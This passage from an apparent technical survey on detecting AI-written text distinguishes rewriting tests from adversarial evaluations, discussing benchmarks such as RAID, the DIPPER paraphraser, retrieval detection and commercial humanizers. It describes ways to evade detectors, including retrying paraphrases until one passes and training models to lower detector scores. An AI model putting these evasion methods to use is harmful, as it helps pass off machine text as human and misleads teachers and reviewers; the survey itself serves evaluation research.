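| RAIDAR with an untrained Llama | 0.797 | 0.794 |
| Llama trained directly as a classifier | 0.977 | 0.656 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.671 | 0.510 |

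L2R lost very little, but the test was easier than it seems because one of the 200 prompts behind L2R's training data already asked for this kind of rewording. On an unfamiliar data set, L2R did worse than the untrained Llama, with an AUROC of 0.656 compared with 0.693, although a version with fewer trainable parameters reached 0.740.

How the team made its AI texts matters even more for interpreting these scores. The example prompts are all instructions to refine, rephrase or otherwise rewrite a given text, so the AI texts appear to be human passages reworded by a model. If so, L2R learned to separate human originals from AI rewrites of human text. Its high AUROC then measures how well it detects the marks of the rewriting model, and an essay that a student had polished with AI would probably fall on the AI side of its threshold.

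In *MAGRET*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) also compare a text with its rewrites to detect AI text and identify the source model. They aim to cover closed commercial models, whose internal probabilities a detector can't access.

GECScore uses a model to correct a text's grammar instead of rewriting it more generally, then measures how similar the corrected version is to the original. People tend to make more grammatical errors than language models, so human text usually changes more. Wu (2024) reports an average AUROC of 0.987 and strong robustness to paraphrasing.

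GECScore's robustness to paraphrasing is plausible for AI text, because a fluent paraphraser adds few errors. But the same paraphraser would correct most of the errors in a human draft, so GECScore should tend to classify rewritten human text as AI. A test that rewrites only the AI text can't reveal this.

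## Why surviving a paraphrasing tool is not the same as resisting an attacker

Researchers often call paraphrasing an "attack" on detectors, even when they use a general rewriting tool that wasn't tuned to evade detection. An adversarial robustness evaluation measures how a detector performs when someone chooses changes to make it fail, whereas a rewriting test measures how much evidence of authorship remains in texts after changes made without that aim. Both can use the same paraphraser, texts and detector, but their results support different conclusions.

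| | Rewriting test | Adversarial robustness evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What is being studied | The texts | The detector |
| Who chooses the change | The experimenter, before seeing any detector scores | An attacker, real or simulated, who wants the detector to fail |
| Whether the rewriter sees detector scores | No | Often; the study should state what the attacker knows |
| Whether the classifier may be retrained | Yes, on rewritten texts of both kinds | Yes, but the attacker may then adapt to the new version |
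| Which metric counts | AUROC or minimum total variation distance, for rewritten human against rewritten AI text | Detection rate at a low false positive rate, under the most damaging change allowed |
| What may be concluded | Success proves that the texts still differ; failure may only mean a weak classifier | A successful attack proves a weakness; a failed one may only mean a weak attacker |

### Threat models and adaptive attacks

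The ideas in the right-hand column come largely from research on image classifiers, which can misread a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In AI-text detection, the goal is usually to have AI text pass as human. The attacker's knowledge can range from nothing, through the scores that a public detector returns, to every detail of how the detector works.

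Limiting what an attacker can change matters because an attacker who could change anything could swap the essay for a different one. For images, researchers usually limit the size of the change. Carlini and colleagues give malware as a case where the size of the change may not matter, but the disguised program must still do its damage. Similarly, a reworded text must keep its meaning, so an evaluation that doesn't check the meaning has no clear threat model.

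Once the threat model is fixed, the evaluation should use adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence after studying it. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to attacks not tailored to the defence "necessary but not sufficient". They also advise developers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, since its design is unlikely to stay secret.

Even adaptive tests can be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the developers had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but Tramèr and colleagues still pushed the accuracy of every defended classifier well below the published figure. They used known techniques, but more carefully than the developers had. One common mistake had been to reuse an attack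 adapted to an older defence. They conclude that this kind of test cannot be automated, because no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences.

Claims that a text detector is "robust to paraphrasing" often rest only on running texts through a tool that has no connection with the detector and counting how many the detector still catches. Most of the thirteen defences had passed harder tests than that before researchers broke them. However, those researchers had full access to the classifiers, while users of a commercial detector see only its output, so the comparison doesn't show how easily an ordinary user could defeat such a detector.

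### Average cases and worst cases

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test from changes that nobody had optimised, such as fog, motion blur and JPEG compression. It applies 15 kinds of damage, each at five strengths, to a standard collection of photographs. Their measure of robustness is an average:

E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

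where x is an image, y its correct label, f the classifier and c a change drawn about as often as it occurs in the real world. Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum:

min_δ P( f(x + δ) = y )

where δ is any change within a size limit, including changes tailored to the classifier.

A detector's average detection rate across paraphrasing tools can be much higher than its rate against someone who picks the best tool for each text. Suppose that a detector examines 100 AI texts and that each of five tools makes it miss ten of them, for an average detection rate of 90%. If each tool affects a different ten texts, someone who could pick the right tool for every text would reduce the rate to 50%. If all five tools affect the same ten texts, the rate would stay at 90%. A test with only one tool gives 90% in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

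Ordinary testing is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, whereas an attacker would search for that input.

A classifier can also handle ordinary changes well even if it fails against an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, still made a classifier's predictions considerably more stable under everyday changes to an image. Similarly, a detector that a determined attacker can defeat might still work well on essays that students have put through an ordinary paraphraser.

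Hendrycks and Dietterich were testing classifiers, so they discourage training on the kinds of damage in their benchmark. Such training would hide how a classifier performs on changes it wasn't trained on. A rewriting test doesn't need this rule, because it is meant to find whatever signal remains in the texts.

### RAID as an attack benchmark and as a rewriting test

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of more than six million texts, covering 11 language models and eight kinds of writing. Each text appears in its original form and in 11 altered versions. One is a paraphrase by DIPPER, and most of the others make small changes to spelling, words or typography. Dugan and colleagues call all 11 "adversarial attacks", but their imagined adversary knows nothing about the detector and gets only one attempt, so detector scores never influence the text. Carlini and colleagues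 would regard this as a bare minimum for a security test, though it is close to what a rewriting test requires.

The table gives the share of AI texts each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 5% of human texts. The names in brackets show whose output the RoBERTa classifiers were trained on.

| Detector | Type | Unaltered | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base (GPT-2) | Trained | 59.1% | 68.9% |
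| RoBERTa-large (GPT-2) | Trained | 56.7% | 72.9% |
| RoBERTa-base (ChatGPT) | Trained | 44.8% | 49.2% |
| RADAR | Trained | 70.9% | 67.3% |
| GLTR | Likelihood-based | 62.6% | 47.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Likelihood-based | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| LLMDet | Likelihood-based | 35.0% | 28.5% |
| Binoculars | Likelihood-based | 79.6% | 80.3% |
| GPTZero | Commercial | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| Originality.ai | Commercial | 85.0% | 96.7% |
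| Winston | Commercial | 71.0% | 52.6% |
| ZeroGPT | Commercial | 65.5% | 46.7% |

(ZeroGPT could not reach the 5% target for some kinds of writing and flagged up to about half of the human texts there.)

As a security test, the table shows that paraphrasing weakened seven of the twelve detectors, two of them by more than 18 percentage points. The effect looks much smaller when the table is read as a rewriting test, because the average detection rate fell only from 64.2% to 62.2%. Originality.ai had the best result after paraphrasing, 96.7%, which means that the total variation distance between the paraphrased AI texts and the human texts was at least 0.92, ignoring sampling error. Its result on the unaltered AI texts implies a minimum of only 0.80. The paraphrased texts were still easy to distinguish from human writing, so the losses at Winston and ZeroGPT reflect what those detectors looked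 for.

These results don't show how much of that difference came from the original author. The table covers only AI texts, so it can't rule out that Originality.ai was detecting DIPPER's own style. Dugan and colleagues suggest something similar for the RoBERTa classifiers trained on GPT-2 text, whose scores also rose. DIPPER is built on T5, a model from the same period as GPT-2 and RoBERTa that was trained on similar data, so its paraphrases may resemble the classifiers' training examples.

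The benchmark may include paraphrased human texts, which someone could compare with paraphrased AI texts to settle the question. Its total of 6,287,820 texts is exactly twelve times the number of unaltered human and AI documents combined, which implies that Dugan and colleagues altered the human documents too.

RAID also shows that surviving one kind of change is weak evidence of security. Originality.ai's detection rate rose after paraphrasing, but two of the other ten changes cut it to below 10%. Nobody had designed either change to defeat Originality.ai. The company may have fixed these weaknesses since 2024, but a test that used only a paraphraser would have missed them.

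Ordinary paraphrasing can make AI text easier for a detector to flag, while changes aimed at that detector can make it harder. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) tested Fast-DetectGPT on Reddit comments. Its AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.81 after DIPPER paraphrased the AI comments. In a separate test, on text from language models trained to lower Fast-DetectGPT's scores, its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35. Wang and colleagues cite another study in which plain paraphrasing could make text easier for Fast-DetectGPT to flag, while paraphrasing guided by a detector evaded even robust detectors.

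### Why a successful attack does not show that the texts are inseparable

In 2023, Krishna and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration that paraphrasing can defeat detectors. They introduced DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of English translations of the same novels. They intended it as a stress test for detectors, but they did not train it on detector scores, and they paraphrased each text only once.

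At a 1% false positive rate, DetectGPT caught 70.3% of passages that GPT-2 XL had written. It caught 28.7% after the lightest rewording and 4.6% after the heaviest. The well-known 4.6% figure is the lowest of several results, but nobody searched for the paraphrase of each passage that was most likely to evade the detector. The experiment aimed to evade detection, as an attacker would, but it was designed as a test that rewrites only the AI text.

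A detection rate of 4.6% at 1% false positives is close to guessing, but it doesn't show that paraphrasing removed nearly all the evidence, because other detectors in the same study caught more of the reworded text. On answers to questions, also written by GPT-2 XL, the heaviest rewording cut DetectGPT's rate from 74.9% to 7.6%, while the rate for OpenAI's text classifier fell from 59.2% to 32.7%. DetectGPT's result implies a total variation distance of at least 0.07 between the reworded and human answers, and the classifier's result implies at least 0.32. The classifier was itself a weak detector, which OpenAI withdrew in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

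Krishna and colleagues then showed that the company running a language model could also identify paraphrased text through a method they call retrieval. The company stores everything its model writes. To check a text, it searches these records for the most similar output and flags the text if the match is close enough. Retrieval recognised 97.8% of the same reworded answers in a database of 3,000 outputs. In a larger test with 15 million stored outputs, it found 97.3% of paraphrased book-style passages and 80.4% of Wikipedia-style ones, while flagging 1% of human texts.

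Retrieval works because a paraphrase keeps most of the content, but it has clear limits:

- It works only for models whose developer keeps such records, so it can't cover open models that people run themselves.
- It needs about 50 tokens of text, and with only 20 it found less than a quarter of the paraphrases.
- It becomes less reliable as the records grow. The rate for Wikipedia-style passages was 90.0% with one million stored outputs.
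- It creates a privacy risk, because outsiders could use the service to learn about other people's conversations with the model.

Krishna and colleagues say both that retrieval contradicts the limit on detection that Sadasivan and colleagues derived, and that the proof of that limit doesn't apply to retrieval. The second statement is more accurate, because the proof concerns detectors that have only the text to go on. A retrieval detector also has a record of everything the model has generated, so it can recognise those texts however similar the model's writing is to human writing.

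Retrieval checks only whether one company's model has produced similar content before, so it reveals little about how AI writing differs from human writing. If a student asked the model to polish an essay, the company would store the polished version and could later match it, even though the student wrote the original.

Rivera Soto and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on stored outputs. They also ran StyleDetect on text from the models trained to lower Fast-DetectGPT's scores. StyleDetect compares a text's style with 100 examples of the original model's writing. Its AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.97 before that training. The 100 examples gave StyleDetect an advantage over Fast-DetectGPT, but they can't explain the whole result, because a control detector that used the same examples to compare meaning instead of style reached only 0.66.

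Fast-DetectGPT's scores also retained some signal. Its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, but reversing its rankings would bring it back to 0.65.

Rivera Soto and colleagues also produced rewritten texts that no detector they tried could reliably recognise one at a time. But the detectors could again tell human from machine writing when they pooled enough documents from the same source, as the theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues would predict.

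### Humanizers and repeated attempts

Humanizers make the two kinds of experiment harder to separate, because vendors build them to get past detectors. Karr and colleagues report that Undetectable AI promises to refund the cost of humanizing a text if a detector flags the result. An experimenter who runs a humanizer once, without looking at detector scores, may therefore be using a tool that its vendor has already tuned against the detector in the study.

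A user can also attack a detector with an ordinary paraphraser by rewriting a text several times and keeping whichever version passes. Krishna and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it, because it requires access to the detector. Many commercial detectors are open to anyone, so the attack is realistic against them. A detection rate measured on single rewrites will then overstate how well the detector performs against people who retry.

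These are good reasons to doubt that a detector is secure, but we can still measure separability. The data-processing inequality holds whatever a tool was built to do. If human and AI texts go through the same humanizer and the same selection among its outputs, any remaining difference must come from the originals.

Once an attack targets a detector, the experimenter can no longer use that detector to measure whether the text is distinguishable from human writing. If its scores helped to select a text, it will classify the text as human regardless of what other evidence remains. The measurement needs a classifier that had no influence on the paraphrasing tool or on the choice of outputs.

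Switching to another detector may not be enough, because detectors that rely on similar signals tend to fail together. Rivera Soto and colleagues trained models to lower Fast-DetectGPT's scores, and those models also lowered the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.66 to 0.34, though they weren't trained against it. Both detectors rely on how predictable the wording is. The result for StyleDetect, which uses a different kind of evidence, hardly changed. The safest choice is probably a new classifier trained on both kinds of humanized text.

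Research on human authorship separates the same two questions. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026) surveys methods for identifying who wrote a text. It leaves out deliberate rewriting to hide an author, except where the rewriting changes the texts the methods compare. It treats editing by a language model as a change of circumstances, much like a change of topic or genre. An email edited by a language model could therefore appear both in a study of how people conceal their identity and in a study of how well personal style survives editing.

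### Which studies are which

The clearest rewriting tests are by Sun and colleagues and by Modarres and colleagues. In each, a single general-purpose model reworded every chat model's answers, and the classifiers were trained on the reworded text. Alsadhan's QuillBot experiment and ARB also belong in this group, although both used fixed detectors. Perrone and Romano describe ARB as turning rewriting from a generic attack into a "diagnostic comparison".

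Weber-Wulff and colleagues, Madler, Krishna and colleagues, and Dugan and colleagues all report results for reworded AI text, but no matching results for reworded human text. None of them used a detector's scores to choose the wording. Their results show whether a given detector or classifier still works after one kind of rewording, but they are only weak evidence of the limits on what an attacker could do.

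The experiments on text tuned to lower a detector's scores are adversarial evaluations. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark-removal contest is also one, because the students were trying to defeat a watermark they knew about. Mao and colleagues' test on abstracts worded to escape RAIDAR is a mild example.

Studies of commercial humanizers fall between testing a paraphrasing tool and testing an attacker. The experimenters did not search for the rewrites hardest to detect, but the vendors may have done so beforehand. A low detection rate in such a study is good evidence of a weakness in the detector, but it does little to show that the texts can no longer be told from human writing.

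A few questions are usually enough to place a new study:

1. Did anyone use the tested detector's scores to build the rewriting tool, to choose it or to select among its outputs?
2. Did human texts go through the same tool?
3. Did the classifier train on rewritten text, and if so, on both kinds?
4. Did anyone check that the rewrites kept their meaning?
5. Is the reported figure an average over single rewrites or the worst of several attempts?
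6. If the study claims that a detector is secure, does it say what the attacker knows and can do?

In a test that *Detecting the Machine* (2026) calls "adversarial humanization", a small Qwen model rewrote 200 ChatGPT texts from each of two collections, first lightly and then more heavily. Despite the label, the study reports no use of detector scores to guide the rewriting, and it left the human texts unchanged, so this was a one-sided rewriting test. After the light rewrite, no detector's AUROC fell on either collection. The study attributes this to patterns that Qwen added, but a comparison with unaltered human texts can't separate those patterns from ChatGPT's.

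After the heavier rewrite, the AUROC and the share of AI texts scoring above 0.5 no longer moved together. Many scores had shifted toward 0.5 without clearly reaching the human range.
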